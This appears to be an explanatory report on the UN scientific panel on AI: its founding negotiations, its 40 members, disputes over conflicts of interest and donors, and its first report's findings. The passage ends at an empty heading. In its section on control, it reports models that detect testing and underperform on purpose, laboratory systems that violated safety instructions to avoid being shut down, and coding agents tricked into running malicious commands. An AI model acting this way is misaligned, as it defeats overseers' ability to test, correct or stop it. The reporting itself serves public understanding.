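# The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: its members, its chairs and their views on AI risk

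## How the Panel was created and its members appointed, 2023 to February 2026

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel") is a body of 40 experts who assess existing research on artificial intelligence for the world's governments. The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members to three-year terms in February 2026. Their main task is to write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on its work, the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

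The idea for the Panel came from a temporary group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 after ChatGPT's release. He asked its technologists and academics how to govern AI safely, as Lennon recounts in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a global forum on AI policy in 2024. Governments took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted that September as an annex to the Pact for the Future. They still had to decide who would sit on the Panel, who would choose its members and how much say governments would have over their work.

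### The negotiations of January to August 2025

The President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the talks, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. After consultations in January and February, the ambassadors set out the main ideas in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It proposed open nominations under a selection committee and gave no figure for the Panel's size. It would also have let the Panel start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity to use AI.

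The first full text, the "zero draft", proposed a Panel with two tiers. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, which would run the Panel and oversee everything it published. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the small Expert Committee as agile and asked negotiators to limit the Panel to distilling existing knowledge. The first revision, of 15 May, merged the two committees into a single body of 40, and the size stayed at 40 from then on.

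How to choose the 40 members took longer to settle. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* says the May text proposed an Independent Appointment Committee of 20, half appointed by the Secretary-General and half elected by a new assembly of governments, the "Plenary on AI". The Plenary would also have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. In June, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* removed both bodies. Instead, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 for the Assembly to appoint. This procedure stayed, though the word "closed" was soon dropped.

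In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital criticised the change as a more "state-centric" way of appointing members. That description is only partly accurate, because governments lost their role in choosing the selectors and their standing forum for commenting on the Panel's work, while the Secretary-General gained control of the list. The organisation also reported there that the Group of 77 and China, the negotiating bloc of developing countries, could not support the June draft.

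Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had represented the bloc's 134 countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes that dispute in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to give the Panel administrative guidance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North opposed any such channel. The final text was close to the northern position on supervision, but gave developing countries some of what they wanted on nominations. The second and third revisions had asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to names from governments and from others. The fourth dropped the phrase, and the final text restored it for governments alone.

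Safeguards against conflicts of interest grew stronger over the summer. The June text encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. The third revision made disclosure compulsory, barred UN employees and allowed at most two members of the same nationality. The fourth revision replaced the nationality cap with a cap on affiliation, and the August text included both caps.

Successive drafts of the UN resolution gradually excluded military AI from the Panel's remit. The zero draft's operative paragraphs contained no exclusion. The second revision mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Global Digital Compact. The third limited the resolution itself to that domain, and the fourth extended the limit to the Panel's activities, where it remained. GPD objected that this could prevent the Panel from studying many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications.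 The final wording excludes AI "for military purposes", which describes a use rather than a type of system, so the Panel could still study a commercial model that an army might also adopt.

### The rules of the founding resolution

The outcome was the Panel's founding resolution, A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025. It is four pages long, and its first three paragraphs contain most of the rules that bind the Panel.

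The 40 members are experts who serve in their personal capacity and represent neither a government nor an employer. Their term is three years. The zero draft allowed one renewal, but the final text has no provision on renewal.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the countries with the most AI researchers cannot fill the seats, and neither can any one company or university. The affiliation cap does not limit the technology industry as a whole, and Oweke counts four members whose primary positions are at large US technology firms. Employees of the UN system may not serve. Oweke says governments kept the panel at a distance from the UN to shield the experts from its agencies' competition for mandates and shrinking donor money.

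Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. They must do so when nominated and, if appointed, for as long as they serve. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be published or specify what happens when a member has a serious conflict. It does require voluntary contributions to the Panel to be public.

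The members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs, taking geographical and gender balance into account. Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have picked the chairs. In March 2026 the members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Panel may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

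The Panel must produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may present evidence that bears on a decision, such as how well a safety measure works, but may not tell governments what to decide. The report synthesises and analyses existing research, and the Panel runs no new studies for it. Between reports, the Panel can issue thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on single issues. The co-chairs also hold up to two sessions a year with the General Assembly to report on progress and hear views. These sessions are the only part of the proposed Plenary that was kept.

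The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society at which the Panel presents its report. Participants compare national approaches and discuss cooperation on subjects including safe AI systems, human rights, open-source software and the needs of developing countries. Like the Panel, the Dialogue has no regulatory powers. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. It was launched in New York on 25 September 2025, and its first full session was scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, with the second to follow in New York in 2027. The co-chairs of the New York session are to seek common understandings among governments on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in 2027. At that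 review the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue, well before the first members' term ends in February 2029.

### How the design differs from the IPCC's

Commentators most often compare the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Both synthesise research for governments, but Oweke identifies three large differences in how they do so.

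An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, which allows extensive review of successive drafts. The Panel must report every year, because a survey of AI that took even half as long as an IPCC cycle would describe systems nobody used any more. This leaves less time for checking, and Oweke notes that the Panel's thematic briefs get even less scrutiny than its annual report.

Governments also help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. Approving the summary gives governments a stake in the findings, but the politics of climate change have made approval increasingly hard to obtain. The Panel's report does not need government approval, and UN staff have no power to review or approve its findings. The Panel can therefore publish conclusions that a government might have blocked at the IPCC,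 but governments can more easily ignore a report they never agreed to.

At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure, including the conflict-of-interest policy and how authors prepare reports and reach decisions. Negotiators in New York could not agree on equivalent principles for the Panel and, according to Oweke, settled for a vague resolution out of expediency. The co-chairs and vice-chairs then had to write the rules and apply them without guidance from governments. This arrangement is appealing for a body whose authority depends on its independence, but its clear weakness is that the rules were written by the people they are meant to restrain.

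### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

On 24 September 2025 Guterres told the Security Council that he would soon open a call for candidates. He urged all member states to nominate "eminent, diverse experts", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The call opened the next day and closed on 31 October. Anyone could apply for the unpaid posts, with or without a government's support, by submitting a form and a CV in English. In its *Open Call for Candidates*, the United Nations asked for expertise in AI itself (including safety and alignment), in its applications, or in related fields such as ethics, law and economic impact.

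More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for every seat. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies then reviewed the candidates. On 4 February 2026 Guterres presented his list of 19 women and 21 men. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), they came from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

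Little is public about how the applicants were narrowed to the list of 40. The open call lists the selection criteria but not their weights. According to the FAQ, reviewers assessed every candidate on merit, and the choice then took account of interdisciplinary perspective, geography, gender and levels of development, with due consideration to governments' nominations. Neither page includes a shortlist, the reviewers' names or any scores, or shows how many of the 40 were nominated by governments or how the reviewers treated the interests that candidates disclosed.

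In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres called the review independent. It was hardly independent of the UN, though it may have been independent of governments and companies. Guterres told reporters at the United Nations on 4 February that the same three organisations also supply staff to the Panel's secretariat, with his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, as coordinator. Gill heads the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which governments had been unwilling to entrust with the secretariat, according to Oweke. The founding resolution instead calls for support from across the UN system, including its Inter-Agency Working Group on AI.

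### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*; 72 member states recorded no position. The Assembly held the vote because the United States requested it, and at the same meeting filled two posts on a UN oversight body without a vote.

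Six months earlier the UN General Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without a vote, which means that no state demanded one, though some may still have disagreed with the text. The United States did demand a vote that day on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, and cast the only vote against it. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the UN's summary of the meeting, contains no American statement on the AI resolution, so we can only guess why the United States didn't demand a vote on it.

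The United States publicly opposed UN governance of AI within a month of the founding resolution. At the Security Council on 24 September 2025, the day before the open call and the launch of the Dialogue, the US representative said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports the remark without naming the speaker, whom CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* identifies as Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". The founding resolution required the Assembly to appoint the members, and any state could ask for a recorded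 vote, which gave opponents a second chance to object.

In February the US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a "significant overreach" by an organisation with neither the mandate nor the competence for such work. She told the Assembly that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes two further objections. The US would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and it was concerned about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The charge of regulation is hard to reconcile with a resolution that denies the Panel any power to prescribe policy, although a respected yearly report could influence regulators. The complaint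 about transparency is stronger, because the UN has published little about the selection.

Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote and repeated the bloc's demand for a fair share in shaping AI governance. Spain's delegate, speaking also for Costa Rica, argued that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. Mexico's delegate found a "solid balance" of disciplines and regions on the list and regretted that the list as a whole had been put to a vote. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran asked it to heed developing countries. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

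Ukraine abstained because of one expert, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Neznamov. He cited Neznamov's close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote on Neznamov separately.

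The European Union and 15 other countries, including Ukraine, called on the new members to uphold the Panel's independence. Britain's delegate urged the 40 members to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public.

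## Who the members and co-chairs are, and how independent they are

The 40 members first met on 3 March 2026 in New York, with Guterres present, and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio holds the developed-country post and Ressa the developing-country one.

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI designs. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate expert assessment of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI.

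Ressa co-founded Rappler, a news website in Manila, and is its chief executive. She won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 and is a professor at Columbia University. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, she is a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States. The UN lists two other members as American, so three of the 40 hold US nationality. The cap of two members per nationality evidently applies only to the nationality the UN lists for each member.

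The Panel seems not to have elected any vice-chairs by September 2026, since neither its July report nor the official list of members names one.

### The 40 members

The United Nations' *Panel Members* has a short biography of each member. Of the 40 members, 27 are mainly academics and seven work mainly for companies. The table groups all of them by main post, and the academics also by field. The biographies of Carlos Coello Coello and Haitao Song name no current employer.

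| Main post | Members |
|---|---|
| Academics in machine learning, data science and computer science | Tuka Alhanai (United Arab Emirates), Yoshua Bengio (Canada), Tegawendé Bissyandé (Burkina Faso), Loreto Bravo (Chile), Carlos Coello Coello (Mexico), Teresa Ludermir (Brazil), Vukosi Marivate (South Africa), Yutaka Matsuo (Japan), Joyce Nakatumba Nabende (Uganda), Johanna Pirker (Austria), Balaraman Ravindran (India), Lior Rokach (Israel), Piotr Sankowski (Poland), Bernhard Schölkopf (Germany) |
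| Academics in language technology and human-computer interaction | Mennatallah El-Assady (Egypt), Juho Kim (South Korea), Anna Korhonen (Finland), Rita Orji (Nigeria), Alvitta Ottley (Saint Kitts and Nevis), Martha Palmer (United States) |
| Academics who use AI in the natural sciences | Melahat Bilge Demirköz (Türkiye), Adji Bousso Dieng (Senegal), Vipin Kumar (United States) |
| Academics in ethics, rights and social effects | Mark Coeckelbergh (Belgium), Hoda Heidari (Iran), Aleksandra Korolova (Latvia), Sonia Livingstone (United Kingdom) |
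| Companies | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Ethiopia, Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (France, Google DeepMind), Awa Bousso Dramé (Cabo Verde, CoastGIS), Andrei Neznamov (Russia, Sberbank), Maximilian Nickel (Germany, Meta), Román Orús (Spain, Multiverse Computing), Silvio Savarese (Italy, Salesforce) |
| Research agencies and national programmes | Qinghua Lu (Australia, CSIRO), Leslie Teo (Singapore, AI Singapore), Jian Wang (China, Zhejiang Lab) |
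| Other | Bilal Mateen (Pakistan, the health organisation PATH), Maria Ressa (Philippines, Rappler), Haitao Song (China) |

The members come from 37 countries but work in fewer. At least 11 have their main post outside the country under which the UN lists them. Five of them work in the United States: Heidari at Carnegie Mellon, Dieng and Korolova at Princeton, Ottley at Washington University in St. Louis, and Savarese at Salesforce and Stanford. Orji works in Canada, Korhonen in Britain, Coeckelbergh in Austria, El-Assady in Switzerland, Bissyandé in Luxembourg and Tadesse in Kenya. Pirker, Ressa and Schölkopf each hold a post abroad and also work in their home country.

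At least seven members work mainly in the United States, although the UN lists only two as American. Of the eight members from African countries, four have their main posts in Europe or North America. These four may still know conditions in their home countries well, and Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But counting nationalities overstates how many members do their research with the equipment and funding available in a poorer country.

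Princeton and ETH Zurich each have as many members on the panel as the cap on affiliations allows. Computer scientists far outnumber members from other fields. Coeckelbergh is a philosopher, Livingstone is an expert on children's rights online, and Mateen trained as a physician. Teo, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, is the only member whose biography mentions a career in economics.

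The membership had not changed by September 2026, when the official list still had the 40 names printed in the July report.

### Working methods and the first briefing to the General Assembly

The members formed seven working groups on advances in AI science; applications in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and the management and governance of AI.

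Bengio explained the arrangements on 19 June 2026, when the co-chairs first briefed the General Assembly. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), members ranked the groups and chose those where they felt they could help most. They could read every group's drafts and attend any group's meetings. A volunteer "facilitator" in each group kept the work on schedule and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole Panel, but had no extra say in the discussions.

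In April the members met in person in Madrid, where they set up an editorial group to take urgent decisions about the text. It included at least one volunteer from each working group, and any other member could attend. The Panel held more than 60 online meetings in the three months before its first report, or two or three a week for most members, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Members are unpaid, so those whose employers give them time for the work can presumably take a larger part in it.

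Ressa told the Assembly that nationality had caused less trouble than she expected and that members agreed easily across national lines on most issues. Reaching consensus still had a drawback, because 40 people who must agree "build toward the center". She described the coming report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Any member could challenge the wording, add evidence or record that they could not support a sentence, and she said this dissent "stays visible". In a disclaimer in the published report, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" without saying who disagreed or about what.

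Delegates wanted to know how the Panel would protect its independence. The European Union asked how the Panel kept members' employers out of its internal deliberations and how it managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Pakistan wanted safeguards because large technology companies play such a big part in AI research. Britain asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how members shared the drafting with non-members.

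Ressa answered that the members were a balanced group who served as individuals, drafted collectively and would keep engaging with every region. She acknowledged the "pull" of governments and of a field that depends heavily on industry money, and said the Panel had "held the line". In their closing replies, neither co-chair explained who reviews members' disclosures or when a member must withdraw from a discussion. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, had said the co-chairs could answer some questions later in writing.

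### Ties to companies and governments

Four members work mainly for large US technology companies. Barral leads work on AI research and healthcare at Google DeepMind in Paris. Nickel is a research director at Meta, where he studies the democratic governance of advanced AI and alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, a business software company, and specialises in AI agents among other subjects. Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. All four companies develop or sell AI, so the Panel's findings on, for example, the safety of AI agents could affect their business. No member's official biography mentions a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

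Other members have ties to companies outside the United States. Neznamov, the reason Ukraine abstained in February, is a managing director at Sberbank. Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientist. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and has directed Zhejiang Lab since 2023; his biography does not indicate whether he still has a financial interest in Alibaba. Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS. Three academics also helped found companies: Alhanai (Ghamut), Marivate (Lelapa AI) and Sankowski (MIM Solutions). Excluding Rappler, the biographies list past or present company ties for 11 of the 40 members. The true number could be higher, because each biography is only a few lines long.

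These ties can be relevant to a report's content. In July the Panel cited a Sberbank company blog post about its GigaChat models, an article on the accuracy of a GigaChat-powered health assistant, and papers on Google's watermarking system and Meta's Llama model. A survey of AI could hardly avoid company sources, and citing them is not evidence of favouritism. But the Panel does not explain in its account of its process whether members may draft or edit passages about their own employers' products.

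Some members have public roles in their own countries. Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. They serve on the Panel as individuals, but would find it hard to set aside the policies they have helped to shape.

Bengio's interest is professional, because he leads both the Panel and one of its most important sources, the International AI Safety Report. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had "relied upon" the report for its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The report is an obvious source, but the other members have good reason to check it as carefully as they would a stranger's work.

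Scientific panels have good reasons to include people from industry. The United Nations University (2025) recommended that such panels draw on the private sector "in ways that preserve integrity and avoid conflicts of interest". Companies develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models, and their employees know things about training and testing that outsiders may not. A ban on industry ties would also exclude many academics, because industry funds much AI research.

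The Panel could get some of this knowledge by consulting company researchers without giving them seats. However, members must disclose their interests, while the resolution sets no such duty for outside experts the Panel consults informally. Membership is better if someone checks the disclosures and acts on them. Otherwise, it gives company employees a say in the wording while readers can only guess at their interests. Oweke doubts that the Panel can protect its experts from the influence of large technology companies, and notes that some of the four members' employers have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff.

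### What the members have promised

Members serve as UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without joining its staff. According to the United Nations' July report, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government "or other source". This rules out taking orders from an employer, but a member's salary, shares or career prospects could still affect their judgement.

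To keep the Panel impartial, the United Nations relies mainly on members disclosing those interests and serving in a personal capacity. Before the members took office, a UN official promised safeguards against conflicts of interest in the Panel's dealings with private laboratories, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings. Neither the July report nor the official list of members includes individual disclosures or describes a procedure for assessing them.

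The climate panel has a more developed conflict-of-interest policy, which applies to its leaders and to the authors responsible for its reports (IPCC, 2024). The test is whether a situation could lead "a reasonable person" to question or dismiss the IPCC's work because of a conflict. Disclosure is meant to let someone assess each case, so a potential conflict does not automatically count as a real one.

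### Donors and secretariat

The Panel depends on voluntary contributions. In its July report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder, for money and in-kind support. It does not give amounts or conditions, or say which donors gave which kind of support. In June, Bengio asked the Assembly to keep paying for in-person meetings, which he called vital to the Panel's future work.

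The report also lists the secretariat's staff, which partly answers Britain's question about drafting. Besides staff from Amandeep Gill's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the secretariat had nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN system, including three from UNESCO and two each from the ITU and the UN human rights office. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. To protect the Panel's scientific independence, these three answered to the Panel on content and to the university only on administration. They also had to share their work with the rest of the secretariat, so UN officials could see drafts.

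### The dispute over interests and money

A week after the Panel's first report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the Panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of members' interests. They said these gaps left the public to take the Panel's independence on trust, but stressed that they were not evidence of "capture", meaning control of the Panel by the interests it should assess.

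They also found it awkward that a body that warns about concentrated power in AI depends on three rich governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth". The number of donors probably matters more than their wealth. With only four, losing any one could hurt the Panel, so it may hesitate to offend them.

Tucker and colleagues compared how three other bodies handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The researchers recommended that the Panel publish its members' disclosures in full, set up a standing committee, and require members to step aside from matters where they have a conflict. They also wanted donors to pay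 into a common or protected fund, so that no government's money was tied to a particular output, and a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and Gill's office, which has its own policy mandate.

The proposal for a committee is the most persuasive of these. The IPCC's example suggests that a scientific panel can manage conflicts while keeping disclosures private, provided that someone has the authority to review them. Readers already know that Nickel works for Meta. Publishing his disclosure might also show what shares he owns, but someone would still have to decide whether he should help write about Meta's models.

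The researchers had less reason to call it unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's findings or whether the Panel set its own agenda. The UN's rules give neither governments nor UN officials a right to approve the findings. Bengio had told the Assembly in June that the members chose the working groups' themes themselves, and in its report the Panel claims "full discretion" over the content. Governments do, however, set the date of the Global Dialogue, which determines the deadline for the annual report.

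The critics disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and that Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. In October, three of the five critics published *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), which listed the Panel's "structural opacity" among four concerns about its first thematic brief.

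The British newspaper Byline Times published a more serious allegation on 25 September. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose technology the Panel had assessed. A shared donor is a less direct link than a salary from an AI company. How much it matters depends on who received the money, how much they received and whether they worked on findings about those companies.

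The newspaper also wrote in its headline that the UN acknowledged "conflicts". This could mean that members had declared potential conflicts, as the founding resolution requires, or that the UN accepted that some conflicts had compromised the Panel's work. The second would be a much more serious admission, and the headline alone does not establish it.

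## What the Panel reported about AI risk, July to September 2026

The Panel released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, just under four months after its members first met. The report's central warning is that current safeguards "cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". On 21 September the Panel published a thematic brief on an incident in which AI agents had compromised the systems of two companies. These were the Panel's only publications as of the end of September.

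### A synthesis written in four months

In the July report, the members summarised existing research in seven domains, one for each of their working groups, with more than 380 references. They also added eight findings that cut across the domains. They concentrated on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks and did not attempt to cover them all. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised a comprehensive report in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York that May.

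In the disclaimer about members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", "unilateral" is probably a slip for "unanimous". Members don't have to endorse every point, according to the preceding sentence. A government can therefore cite a finding as the Panel's, but cannot assume that any particular member agrees with it.

### How fast AI is improving and who builds it

One of the Panel's main statistics comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and tracks the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own. According to the United Nations' July report, this length has been doubling every four to seven months, or growing three- to eightfold a year. The doubling time fell from 6.6 months to about 4.6 months after October 2024. If the trend continued, the Panel wrote, agents would soon complete tasks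 that take human programmers days or weeks. The measurements cover only certain software tasks, so they are weaker evidence about work whose results are harder to check.

Scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, rose steeply as well. The Panel's figures run to about May 2026:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier top score | Top score by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models | 8% (16 months earlier) | 45% |
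| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning at PhD level | 36% (2023) | About 95% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% (January 2025) | 88% |

The Panel warned against taking such scores at face value. A model may have memorised published answers during training, and many tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

A few companies in two countries do most of this work. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. These shares are approximate because some owners keep their machines secret. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms built 91% of the total. The supply chain is even more concentrated. ASML (lithography machines), TSMC (advanced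 chip production) and Nvidia (chip design) each hold 80% or more of their market.

The Panel considers this concentration a risk in itself. Private firms decide which safeguards a model gets and when it is safe to release, and most governments lack the staff to check those decisions. Countries that rent foreign models may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards.

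### Harms already under way

AI has made it much easier to produce sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. That count covers only what its staff examined, so the amount in circulation must be larger. The Panel also cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.

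Chatbots also tend to flatter users and agree with them, which is known as sycophancy. The Panel links it to severe mental health incidents, "including documented deaths". Much of the evidence about the chatbots' role in these deaths comes from lawsuits and from a mother's testimony to the US Congress about her 14-year-old son, and courts may yet reach different conclusions about the cause. In a passage on people who use general-purpose chatbots for mental health, the Panel also cites studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions.

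Criminals already use AI to help with cyberattacks, and the Panel expects the threat to grow. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the top score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. Defenders benefit from the same skill. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. AI agents are also targets. In one set of tests, attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

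Persuasion is a less visible harm. Developers can make a model up to 51% more persuasive by training it further after the initial stage, according to research the Panel cites. Between 15% and 40% of the claims these models made were probably false, and these were as persuasive as true ones.

The Panel gives benefits almost as much space, and argues that they depend on how people use the technology. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands from blindness because a network of clinics could already treat them. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved practice scores in mathematics by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved them by 127%. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed when later tested on what they had learned, but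 the tutoring version reduced this effect.

### Why the Panel sees no guarantee of control

The Panel's most important finding on AI agents is that there are "no scientific guarantees" that they will not violate instructions. Developers rely heavily on pre-release tests, which are informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use. The Panel cites research in which models recognised that they were being tested, and other research in which models deliberately underperformed. A model that did both could appear less dangerous than it is. Agents make the problem harder because they can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and groups of agents may fail in ways that tests of a single agent cannot detect.

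Besides a model's answers, researchers can read the reasoning steps it writes out before answering, though this helps only if those steps reflect how it reached the answer. They can also train a second program to estimate from the model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can do this with a company's closed model only if the company gives them deeper access than most now have.

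The Panel also describes a feedback loop. AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would leave less time to solve the control problem.

Most of the July report's direct evidence that AI systems disobey comes from laboratories, where systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These results support the modest claim that nobody can guarantee obedience, but they are weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would disobey or how much damage they would do. The Panel makes a stronger claim when it writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy. This is plausible, but the paragraph containing it cites no source.

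### The evidence dilemma and the gaps in the evidence

Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", citing the International AI Safety Report. If a government acts early, it may adopt rules that fail or that block useful products, but if it waits, a harmful technology may already be in wide use or the damage may be permanent.

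The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests shortening the delay with tests that stay useful for longer as models improve, better methods for examining how models work internally, and monitoring after release. Companies could share anonymised data about how people use their systems, and governments could collect incident reports, as the European Union will require for high-risk systems.

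Whether a government facing the dilemma should act early or wait depends on how bad the possible harm is and whether anyone could undo it. The Panel leans towards acting early. It writes that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible", that the shift to agents "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed" for safer systems. These statements come close to the limit of its non-prescriptive mandate.

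The Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies;
- how AI will affect employment;
- how far AI increases the risk that non-state actors will misuse biology or chemistry;
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its full life cycle;
- what effects the global AI supply chain has;
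- whether existing governance instruments work;
- how people's individual use of AI affects culture, autonomy and society.

The evidence on employment is mixed. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel also finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood".

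The Panel's list of examples omits loss of control, which belongs there because the Panel itself describes keeping agents controllable as an unsolved problem. Another gap affects all the others. Most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking settings, so governments elsewhere have less reason to expect the same results.

### Criticism of the report's content and method

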